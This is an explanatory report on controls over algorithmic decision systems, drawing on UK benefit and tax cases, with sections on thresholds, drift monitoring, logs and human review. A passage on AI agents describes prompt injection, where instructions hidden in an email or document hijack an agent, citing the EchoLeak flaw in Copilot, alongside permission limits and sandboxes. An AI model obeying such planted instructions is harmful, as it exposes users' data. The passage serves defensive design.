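# Layered controls over algorithmic decision systems inside organisations

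## What an algorithmic decision system is, and five kinds of control over it

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to sort job applicants, and welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation. The software may be a set of fixed rules written by an official, a statistical model that learned from past cases, or an AI agent that gathers information and takes several steps on its own. One system can process every case an organisation receives, so a fault in it affects many more people than one official's poor judgement does. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) call an official's bias "retail" and a system's bias "wholesale". To catch wrong decisions, organisations and governments use controls such as tests, second readers, staff training, legal duties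 and outside inspectors.

### What counts as a system, and whose it is

Canadian federal departments must follow special rules when they automate decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies these rules to software that replaces or assists human judgement in an administrative decision, whatever technique it uses. Under full automation, the system decides alone. Partial automation includes producing a score, summary or recommendation that an officer only reads before deciding, so the rules still apply when a human makes the final decision.

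The same guide leaves out automated calculations and plain legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This saves departments a good deal of paperwork, but it is awkward for catching wrong decisions, because an error in a formula can cost a claimant as much money as an error in a prediction. Fixed rules therefore belong in the definition. EU law uses a different test. Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, which hand-written rules may not do. A system also includes more than its model. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) counts the algorithms, the data and the interface together, since all three determine what happens to the person the decision is about.

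The deployer is the organisation that uses a system to make decisions. The vendor is the outside company that builds or supplies it, and the AI Act's closest term is "provider". Under the definitions reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An agency that builds a model for its own use can therefore be both provider and deployer. The term "deployer" is recent, and Yesiltuna (2026) traces how it replaced "user" during the drafting of the Act.

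### One claim, from design to appeal

A British system now in use illustrates the stages. People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to pay their bills before the first payment arrives. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a supervised machine learning classifier assesses the risk of each request before any money goes out. This type of classifier learns from labelled past cases how to sort new ones. DWP made 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its fairness assessment of the model.

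Errors can first enter at the design stage. No database records which requests were truly fraudulent, so designers need a stand-in, such as whether a caseworker rejected a past request. If the stand-in is poor, even a model that predicts it perfectly will be predicting the wrong thing.

The next element is the training data. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that DWP trained its model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. Referrals reflect whom staff suspected as well as who committed fraud. If staff once scrutinised one group more closely, they will have found more fraud there, and a model trained on their files may continue to flag that group more often.

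The model turns each request into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advance and 200 of them are cheating. A threshold that catches 60% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants produces 120 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so about four in five flagged applicants are honest. If the agency lowers the threshold to catch 80% of the cheats, and this flags 15% of the honest applicants, it gets 160 correct flags and 1,470 wrong ones from the same model. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many honest people the agency may trouble for each fraud it stops, though they may well think of it as a technical setting.

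At DWP, a caseworker reviews each flagged request by hand. The caseworker may accept the flag despite contrary evidence (automation bias), or may ask for documents that the applicant cannot find quickly. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor, reports that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals, and that these groups were more likely to have to provide additional evidence. DWP lists the timeliness of payment among the model's effects on claimants. A wrong flag can therefore do harm even when the caseworker reaches the right decision, because the review can delay money the applicant needs that week.

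An organisation can check a flagging system by looking at what staff decide about the cases it flags. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes DWP comparing the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals with the rate at which human decision-makers then rejected the referred requests. If staff clear a much larger share of the flagged people in one group than in another, the system is probably flagging more honest applicants in that group. However, the check is only as reliable as the caseworkers' decisions.

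The last kind of control is notice and appeal. An applicant who receives a refusal with no reasons and no mention of a model cannot point out that the agency holds an old address or has confused two people. Appeals help only those who know they can object and have the stamina to do it. A successful appeal corrects one case, but the fault stays in the system unless someone reports it to the people who maintain the system.

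### Noticing, and the power to intervene

A control is any arrangement that can detect a wrong or unlawful decision, or a faulty system, and then prevent, stop or correct it. It needs both the means to detect a problem and the power to act on it. UKAuthority reported that DWP ran a fairness analysis every week after some evidence of bias towards older claimants. That analysis is part of a control only if the people who read it can change the threshold or suspend the model. Similarly, a director's power to suspend the model is not enough if the director never sees the referral rates. DWP uses the word in a different sense when it calls the model a "fraud prevention control", meaning a control over claimants' fraud. Controls over the system act on the model and on the staff around it.

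Safety engineers define this idea more exactly. *Safety management*, a paper that treats industrial safety as a control problem with many levels, gives four necessary conditions: a model of the system, observability, controllability and a preference function. In a benefit agency, having a model means that someone understands how the score is produced and how it tends to fail. Observability requires data on outcomes, and controllability requires real authority over the software and the casework. A preference function is a settled view of which errors are worse, for example how many delayed payments to honest people are acceptable to prevent one fraud. Agencies can easily miss this condition because the threshold implies a preference even if nobody has discussed it.

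An organisation's control over a decision system is limited by what it can observe. Rasmussen (1997) wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, a study of industrial accidents, that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In fraud detection, an agency observes some outcomes better than others. Caseworkers examine the requests that the model flags, so the agency learns something about those. It learns little about fraud that falls below the threshold unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged requests, and it learns of a wrongful refusal mainly when the applicant complains.

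Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control stops a wrong decision before it takes effect, for example by blocking a launch until testers approve the model. A detective control finds an error that has already happened or is under way. A corrective control puts things right by reversing a refusal, paying arrears, or retraining or withdrawing a model. Under the definition, detection without a route to correction is not a control.

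Rasmussen drew a similar distinction for industrial hazards, between removing the causes of an accident and stopping the chain of events after it has begun. The second approach suits a chemical plant, where engineers know the likely course of an accident and can put barriers across it. Where the course depends on particular circumstances, he argued, protection has to come from removing causes. Wrongful refusals look more like this kind of hazard, because the agency cannot tell beforehand whether a household will borrow from relatives for a fortnight or fall behind on the rent. That is a reason to prefer preventing wrongful refusals. But the agency also has a reason to check applications before paying, because the NAO found that stopping overpayments before they occur gives the best value for money, and those checks delay payments to honest applicants.

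### Five kinds of control

Technical controls are parts of the software, such as a rule that rejects incomplete records, a log of every score, or an alarm that goes off when referral rates drift. They run consistently on every case but detect only the problems that someone thought to specify.

Organisational controls are procedures in the management line, the chain of command from the caseworker up to the senior official responsible for the system. Examples include sign-off before launch and a second reader for difficult cases. Their weakness is that the managers who run them are often also responsible for savings and speed.

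Educational controls act on what people know. A caseworker who understands that most flags are false will read a file differently from one who treats a flag as a finding. Adensamer and colleagues hold that people can fairly be held responsible for a system's decisions only if they have the knowledge and skills to understand and question them. Claimants also need to know, at least, that they can object.

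Legal controls are enforceable duties and rights, but some controls are hard to classify as legal or non-legal. For example, the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment (a study of whom a system may harm, and how) before the system goes into production, and to give notice before decisions. It binds departments much as a law would, but a department can ask an internal government board for an exception.

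Institutional controls are bodies outside the management line. They can sit inside the organisation, like internal audit, or outside it, like courts, regulators and ombudsmen. Two UK examples are the NAO and the IMA, which monitors the post-Brexit rights of EU citizens. The IMA asked whether DWP's advances model used nationality as a risk factor, visited the department, and was assured that it did not (IMA 2026). The details are classified, so outsiders cannot check that assurance. The NAO reported that the model over-referred non-UK nationals. Both accounts can be true, because a model without nationality among its inputs can still use features that are more common among foreign nationals, and an inspector who asks only about inputs will miss this effect.

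Each kind of control can act before, during or after an error. The examples below are illustrations for a benefit agency.

| Kind | Preventive | Detective | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Software rejects incomplete records | Alarm on a shift in referral rates | Return to an earlier model version |
| Organisational | Senior sign-off before launch | Second reading of a sample of closed cases | Manager suspends the model |
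| Educational | Training on what a score means | Caseworker recognises an implausible flag | New instruction after a known failure |
| Legal | Duty to assess impact before use | Right to reasons for a decision | Right to have a refusal reversed |
| Institutional | Regulator's approval before use | Inspection by an outside auditor | Court order to repay |

Several cells depend on one another. A right to have a refusal reversed has little effect without a court or tribunal to enforce it, and the tribunal cannot act until someone who knows of the right brings a claim.

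### Earlier models, and what they mean by a layer

Authors divide these controls differently, partly because they disagree about what a layer is. Rasmussen's layers are levels of authority. His diagram runs from government through regulators and associations, company, management and staff down to the work, which in his field is a hazardous process such as running a chemical plant. Laws, policies and plans pass down through the levels, while incident reports and operating data pass up. Each level has its own pressures and pace, and technology changes faster than management, which changes faster than law. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, one of his examples, people in separate departments decided on cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules, each saving costs locally, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

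The layers in Gasser and Almeida's *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017) are kinds of norm and instrument. The technical layer, at the bottom, contains the algorithms and data, with standards for both. The ethical layer above it contains general principles, and the social and legal layer at the top covers creating institutions and allocating responsibility for regulation. Gasser and Almeida took the idea from network engineering, where layering is a form of modularity that reduces the number of interdependencies anyone must analyse at once. Layering also lets governments begin with standards and principles for algorithms and leave specific legislation for later.

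In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats each layer as a group of people who can act, and gives five recommendations to each of three groups. He recommends audit trails, engineering workflows, two kinds of testing and explainable interfaces for software teams. For organisations, he recommends a safety culture, which includes training, reports of near misses and internal review boards. At the industry level, he lists regulation, audits by accounting firms, insurance, civil society groups and professional bodies.

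The hourglass model comes from the University of Turku. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) places the environment at the top (binding law, voluntary principles and stakeholder pressure), the organisation at the narrow waist and the individual AI system at the bottom. Requirements flow down from the environment, and the organisation must translate them into daily practice for each system. Information also has to travel back up, or management loses track of which systems it has. Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with companies and tried it at a large Finnish financial firm.

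Schemes therefore classify the same control differently. Shneiderman's list places an internal review board under the organisation, but a scheme that divides controls by independence counts the board as institutional if it does not answer to the managers whose systems it reviews. Shneiderman treats training as part of safety culture, while the hourglass model treats it as one of several organisational resources. The European Parliamentary Research Service groups education with watchdogs and whistleblowers under "awareness raising". Treating education as a separate kind of control is thus a minority choice. The case for it is that education fails differently from other controls, because the organisation loses knowledge when staff leave and no dashboard shows the loss.

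Rasmussen disagrees more deeply with the modular view of Gasser and Almeida, who value layers because they allow parts to be considered separately. He held that studying each level separately was a mistake, because people at one level adapt to changes at another, sometimes cancelling out a safety improvement. For controls over decisions about people, his warning seems more important than that advantage. A caseworker who hears that the model has passed a fairness test, for example, may well read flagged files less carefully. These layered models are designs for arranging work, and they don't show that the controls in them stop wrong decisions.

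### Why one control is rarely enough, and why many may not be

Each control covers only part of the process. A test before launch uses past data, a reviewer sees one file, and an appeal body sees only the people who appeal. Amsterdam's welfare department, for example, tested a model called Smart Check, which used 15 data points to select applications for investigation. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch algorithm register that a bias analysis had found the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had already revised the model after biased results in earlier tests, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A live pilot, serving as a second control, then revealed remaining biases that the first had missed, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The Pulitzer Center notes that officials had followed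 emerging best practice and spent heavily on the system.

The opposing worry is that many weak controls provide assurance without much protection. Rasmussen argued that where several defences back one another up, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. Nobody notices the breach, it saves time or money, and it becomes routine. Under steady pressure on costs, he expected such defences to degenerate systematically until an ordinary slip was enough to cause an accident. In a benefit agency, for example, testers might relax because a caseworker will look at every flag, while the caseworker relies on the testers and the director cites both checks to the auditor.

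The worry is strong, but it is not a reason to have only one control. Rasmussen described how designers of nuclear plants dealt with it. They used protective systems that work independently, and assumed that operators could and would verify each system's failure rate separately while the plant ran. An agency could similarly plant known errors among its cases and count how many each control catches on its own. Without such counts, neither the agency nor its auditor can tell whether each control works or relies on the others.

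## Technical controls built into the system

### Input checks

Before a system scores a case, software can check the data for missing fields, impossible dates and duplicate records. It can also compare one source with another. If the two differ, the software can hold the case, ask for a correction or exclude the case from automatic action.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, showed the value of a cross-check when it dropped one from its Child Benefit enquiries. It matched claims against Home Office travel records to find parents who seemed to have left the UK and not come back. In a 2024 pilot, it first searched its payroll tax records (PAYE) for signs that the parent still worked in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that this check removed 12% of the matches, and that HMRC kept paying those families. HMRC expanded the scheme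 in August 2025 and left the check out of about 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process", according to a government answer published by UK Parliament (2025). PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that by the end of December HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants under enquiry, or 72%.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* attributes a much higher level of suspensions among eligible families to the missing payroll check. Its absence probably does not explain all of them. If the 2025 cases resembled those in the pilot, the check would have removed only about one in eight. The travel records also had gaps, for example where people from Northern Ireland flew home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. A payroll check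 also cannot help a parent without a job. Input checks detect disagreement between sources, so they miss an error when two databases hold the same wrong address.

### Decision thresholds

If an organisation can put a cost on each kind of error, it can calculate where the threshold for flagging a case should be. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging the claim costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, on average, and letting it through costs *p* × the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging is cheaper when *p* exceeds

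cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fraud).

If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 9% of claims with a score of 0.09 turn out to be fraudulent. It still fails if the organisation counts only its own costs. A week without money causes the family serious hardship but barely affects the agency, so that hardship changes the threshold only if someone includes it in the cost of a false alarm.

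### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A system can pass uncertain cases to a reviewer instead of deciding every case itself. The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something.

Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, a review costs *r*, and the system's decision on a case has a probability *p* of being wrong. Leaving the case to the system costs *pL* on average, and sending it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs *r*, so referral is cheaper when *p* is greater than *r*/*L*. If a wrong decision costs 500 and a review costs 25, the system should refer any case whose error probability exceeds 25/500, or 0.05.

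Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share *e* of cases wrong, a referral costs *r* + *eL* on average, so the system should refer a case when *p* is greater than *r*/*L* + *e*. With a reviewer error rate of 10%, a referral costs 25 + 50 = 75, and the threshold rises to 75/500, or 0.15. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to refer a case when the system's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of the review.

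The difference between the two thresholds can be large in practice. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, 800 have an error probability of 2%, 150 have 10% and 50 have 30%, and that reviewers get 10% of cases wrong.

| Policy | Cases referred | Cost of reviews | Cost of wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 0 | 0 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Refer above 0.05 | 200 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 23,000 |
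| Refer above 0.15 | 50 | 1,250 | 18,000 | 19,250 |

An agency that assumes its reviewers are perfect and refers cases above 0.05 pays for 200 reviews and ends up no better off than with none. In 150 of those cases the reviewer is no more accurate than the system.

The value of *e* should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they would receive, which may differ from their average because cases that are difficult for software are often difficult for people too. If reviewers got 30% of the hardest 50 cases wrong, the threshold for those cases would be 0.35 and referring them would no longer be worthwhile. Estimating reviewers' actual error rate requires evidence on human review.

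Chow's rule also stops giving the best balance of errors and referrals when the probability estimates are wrong. The study *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this using remote-sensing images from several kinds of sensor, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Confident mistakes are worse, because a system that relies on a faulty travel record will report a low error probability and never refer the case.

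Systems that refer uncertain cases to a person need particular care with rare cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested conformal prediction, a method that lists every answer it cannot rule out for a case. Designers tune the method so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases, and the system refers a case when the list contains both possible answers or neither. Across 15 public datasets, including loan defaults and card fraud, when the method was tuned on all cases together, the list contained the right answer for only 30.5% of the rare class, because the common cases met the 90% target almost by themselves. Tuning each class separately raised this to 92.2%, but also raised the share of cases referred to a person from 12.5% to 38.3%.

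An agency with enough staff for only 12% of its cases can't use the better setting. Singh and colleagues also calculated that, under their standard costs, the savings disappear once reviewers err in about 18% of cases. These are benchmark results with simulated reviewers. Real referral has other risks, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal errors across groups and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

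### Disparity tests

Some faults show up only across many decisions. A disparity test compares outcomes between groups, so it needs a record of each person's group, which many organisations do not hold. The most familiar measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If software shortlists 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. US guidelines on hiring use four-fifths, or 0.8, as a benchmark. Since 0.6 is well below that, the employer should look for the input, rule or threshold that produces the gap.

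The ratio does not prove discrimination. Selecting three out of ten women and five out of ten men also gives 0.6, although the difference is only two people. The ratio does not identify a cause either. If the law requires a licence for the job, and 30% of the women and 50% of the men who apply hold one, software that selects exactly the licence holders will produce 0.6 as well. Women may not have had a fair chance to get the licence, but that can't be determined from the software's output.

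Selecting two groups at equal rates does not prove that a system is fair. Software could select the same proportion of men and women, for a perfect ratio of 1, while picking the best-qualified men and choosing women at random. The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the bank refuses the second group twice as often (4% against 2%). With a fraud model, the harm falls on the few people it flags, so a test on approvals alone could hide most of the problem.

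Another kind of test compares errors, for example the share of honest applicants that the system flags in each group. DWP attempted this when it compared how often caseworkers rejected flagged requests from different nationalities. The two kinds of test can give different results. In the licence example, the software makes no errors in either group but still fails the four-fifths benchmark. An organisation should decide which gap matters before it runs the tests, because a team that chooses afterwards can pick the test it passed.

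### Drift monitoring

A model that passes every test at launch can become unreliable as its applicants change. Drift monitoring compares recent cases with those the developers used to build the model. Lenders rely on it because outcomes arrive late. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank predicting defaults over the next 12 months must wait up to a year to learn whether it was right.

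The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). It takes the share of cases in each category now (actual) and when the developers built the model (expected):

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose half of a lender's applicants were homeowners and half were renters when it built the model, and the split is now 70/30. Homeowners contribute 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.067. Renters contribute −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.102. The PSI is the sum of the two, about 0.17.

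By the common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one, so the lender's shift of 20 percentage points counts as small. These thresholds are conventions, and du Pisanie and colleagues point out that they ignore the number of cases and categories, although both affect how large the index gets by chance. The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two samples. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single small category can dominate the index and cause false alarms. This risk is easy to exaggerate, because a category that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of customers adds only about 0.006.

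Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem. With 100,000 customers, a change from 50% to 50.5% men is statistically significant, but hardly any lender would care.

When the index triggers an alarm, an analyst has to find the cause, because the index does not identify it. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that runs a credit check on everyone for marketing. Every customer's count of recent enquiries goes up, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign rates them all as riskier, though the customers themselves have not changed. Monitoring only the average score is no substitute for the index, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

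Recent evidence suggests that these alarms are easy to set badly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset in which nothing changed. With the alarm threshold at 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases a day, about 12 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200, and no days with 300 or more.

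With ten categories and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so if a monitor tracks 14 variables, at least one will usually exceed 0.2. A small council or employer that copies a bank's settings could get alarms every day and soon stop reading them.

A detector that rarely raises an alarm may be no better than one that raises many false ones. One of the other methods Singh tested gave very few false alarms but missed nearly all the shifts deliberately introduced in the simulation. The paper claims that a correction for running many tests also cut false alarms, but its counts are the same with and without the correction, so the claim needs checking.

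*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, notes that methods based on the distribution of data do not need outcomes, but may detect shifts that do not affect performance. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops with practitioners in 2025, according to its summary of the work. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), records gaps in current methods and repeated calls from practitioners for guidance. A summary by the consultancy Iason lists difficulties including model drift, obtaining reliable data on true outcomes, and logs scattered across systems. These accounts of what practitioners find hard suggest that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence that anyone would notice a fault. They give no failure rate, and none of the sources measures how many wrong decisions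 monitoring prevents in a working organisation.

### Logs

A log records what happened in each case. For a benefit decision, it should hold the input data, the versions of the model and the rules, the score, the threshold in force, the output, and what the reviewer did. The system adds an entry for every decision, but logging leads to corrections only if someone reads the log. Its main uses are to reconstruct disputed cases and to find everyone else affected by the same fault.

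AI agents need longer records because they take several steps. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose recording the chain from the source data through the inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, add that the records should be tamper-evident. One way is to store in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, the code stored in the next one no longer matches it.

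Logs often fail through small omissions. If the agency overwrites the old threshold when it sets a new one, nobody can later establish why the system flagged a claimant in March. Detailed logs also contain sensitive information about people, so Qi and colleagues recommend removing personal details where the record does not need them. But an agency may need those details to find and repay the people affected, so it may have to keep identities in a separate file with tighter access.

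### Explanations

An explanation connects a system's output to the inputs behind it. A log can record a score of 0.82 without recording the reasons for it. Some models are simple enough that people can read the reasons directly, such as a credit scorecard that takes off 40 points for two missed payments. For complex models, developers use additional software that estimates how much each input moved the score, or searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the result. A refusal, a complaint or a reviewer opening the file can trigger the explanation. The reader then compares the reasons with the facts and objects if they don't match. The law determines whether an applicant can demand an explanation.

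Giving a specific reason for a decision can be very useful when the data behind it is wrong. If HMRC tells a parent that it has no record of a return flight, the parent can send a boarding pass. A letter that mentions only "residency concerns" gives the parent much less to respond to.

Explanations fail when they do not match what the model did. The software that generates them only approximates a complex model, and it may list income as the main reason when the postcode mattered more. Qi and colleagues warn in a survey of research that unfaithful explanations may lead people to trust a system more than it deserves, but they give no figures on how often this happens in use. An organisation can plant errors and test whether its reviewers correct more of them with the explanation or without it. Even a faithful explanation only shows why the model produced its output, and that reason may be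 a bad one.

### Permission limits for AI agents

An ordinary scoring model produces a number, but an AI agent can also search files, send letters and change records, so its designers must control its actions as well as its conclusions. Darapaneni and colleagues call this a move from access control to action control. They distinguish between the data an agent may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take.

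The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. A benefit agency might let an agent read a claim and draft a letter, but not suspend a payment. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the software checks the action against a list of permitted actions. It carries out those on the list, and for any other action it either blocks it or asks a person to approve it. Designers can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions cannot reach live records.

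An attacker can abuse permissions that the agent legitimately holds. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or email that the agent will read, and the agent treats them as part of its task. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Copilot had to read emails to be useful, so Microsoft could not ban it from reading them.

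Permission limits also do little about permitted actions that are wrong. An agent allowed to send letters can send 10,000 mistaken ones. A cap on actions per hour, with an automatic cut-off, limits the damage while someone investigates. Darapaneni and colleagues include such a "budget and breaker" function in their design. Managers who bought the agent for its speed will want a high cap, but one set too high offers little protection.

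### Stopping and rolling back

Stopping a system can mean halting new decisions, returning to an earlier version of the software, or reversing the effects of decisions already made. The first two may take minutes, but the third can take months because staff must identify the people affected, check their cases and repay them.

HMRC had to restore payments and change its process. After widespread complaints, it announced that it would contact parents before stopping payments and give flagged families a month to confirm that they still lived in the UK, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. The National Audit Office reports that a second rollout began in March 2026 under a more controlled approach called "hypercare".

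The most important change was that payments now continue by default while HMRC makes its enquiries, whereas under the old process an unresolved doubt left the family without money. As a result, some money will go to people who are not entitled to it. Any stop mechanism needs a rule for what happens to waiting cases, and it is better to set that rule before an emergency.

A stop mechanism needs a trigger, such as a limit on the share of flags that reviewers overturn, and a named person who can act on it without asking the project's sponsor. The mechanism fails if the organisation has dismissed the staff who could handle cases by hand, or if the earlier version it would restore contains the same fault. It also fails for actions that nobody can undo, so the system should require approval before taking them.

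### Faults that nobody specified

All these controls compare a case with something a person chose to write down: a valid range, a cost, a list of groups, an expected distribution or a set of permissions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) observes that machines do exactly as instructed, but managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as machines require. Experienced staff often use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, and automation removes that safeguard.

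Suppose a programmer codes a disability payment as income although the law excludes it. The data are complete, so they pass the input check. The calculation follows a fixed rule and has no error probability, so the system refers no cases for review. The mix of applicants doesn't change, so the drift alarm isn't triggered. The log records the arithmetic correctly, and the explanation correctly gives excess income as the system's reason for refusal. A disparity test might reveal the fault, but only if someone compared disabled applicants with others.

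A badly chosen target variable causes similar problems. An employer that wants good workers might use data on past employees to train a model to predict who will stay longest. The model may then favour people who have few chances to leave, and it will still pass accuracy tests because they use the same target.

Even a careful disparity test can fail if the labels are biased. Suppose caseworkers wrongly recorded 50 honest people from one group as fraudulent, but made no such mistakes with another group. A model that matches the records exactly will flag those 50 people. A test that compares false flags between the groups will show none in either, because it uses the same records to determine who was honest.

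Independent validation can expose these faults, but more monitoring of the same data will not. A simple exercise can also expose them if experienced staff decide a random sample of cases afresh from the law and the original documents, without seeing the system's output or the earlier decision.

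## Human review of individual decisions

Many of the controls described so far rely on a person to review individual cases. Software refers uncertain cases to a reviewer, an explanation helps only if someone compares it with the facts, and an AI agent may need approval before it stops a payment. The law adds to this reliance, because some rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

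Organisations also use reviewers' decisions to evaluate and retrain their models. DWP judged whether its model's higher referral rate for foreign nationals was fair partly by how often caseworkers rejected the referred requests. An agency that retrains a model on past casework uses such decisions as training labels. If caseworkers simply follow the flags, the fairness comparison will show nothing wrong and the new model will reproduce the old one's mistakes.

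### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks, such as a document, details from a phone call or knowledge of an unusual rule. In HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries, an officer who checked only the travel record the software had used would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion, but a recent payslip could have corrected it.

A reviewer needs time to find evidence such as a payslip, and must know the rules and have some idea of how the system tends to fail to judge what that evidence proves. The reviewer also needs the authority to override the output, and must not be worse off for using it. Organisations can easily penalise overrides by accident. Suppose a caseworker can accept a flag with one click, but needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reject it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government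 Algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists such requirements among the mechanisms that researchers should evaluate. They may well prevent careless overrides, but they also make accepting the flag the quicker choice for anyone with a daily target. An agency could instead ask for a short reason for either decision, or have a supervisor read a random sample of accepted and rejected flags.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out these needs more formally. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and draws on law, psychology and philosophy as well as computing. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement,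 established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that test, a review process fails if the same people still receive wrong refusals, even if the reviewer signs every file on time.

In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. A claimant's letter could be in a database the caseworker cannot open, or on a part of the screen that nobody scrolls down to. The caseworker could also read the letter and not realise that a hospital stay abroad leaves the entitlement intact. To intervene, the reviewer must have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable action must exist and be practical at that moment.

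### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that a system needs at least three levels of human oversight, which they call "layers". In the real-time layer, people check individual outputs and can change or stop them before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or redesign the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulatory and contractual duties. One person can have a role in more than one layer.

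The division matters because a caseworker sees one file at a time. Someone who clears six flagged pensioners in a morning may suspect that the model is biased against older people, but cannot confirm it from six files and cannot change the model. The framework therefore lets the caseworker report the suspicion to the systemic layer. Otherwise, caseworkers would have to keep making the same correction every day.

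Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. These trials tested whether the template was feasible and useful for planning. They don't show that filling it in reduces wrong decisions.

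### Experiments with scores and predictions

Psychologists first studied automation bias mainly in aviation. They distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. People's claims about their own independence are therefore poor evidence that they review carefully.

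Later experiments involved decisions about people. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Participants earned more for reporting their true predictions, and some also saw a risk score from a machine learning model. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the model alone. Green and Chen also found that participants could not judge how accurate they or the model were, and that using the score led to higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants.

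In a second set of experiments, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) varied how people received the score. Some variations improved performance, and Green considers one of the promising ones to be asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's. But under every condition, they found that people failed to adjust their reliance to how well the model was performing.

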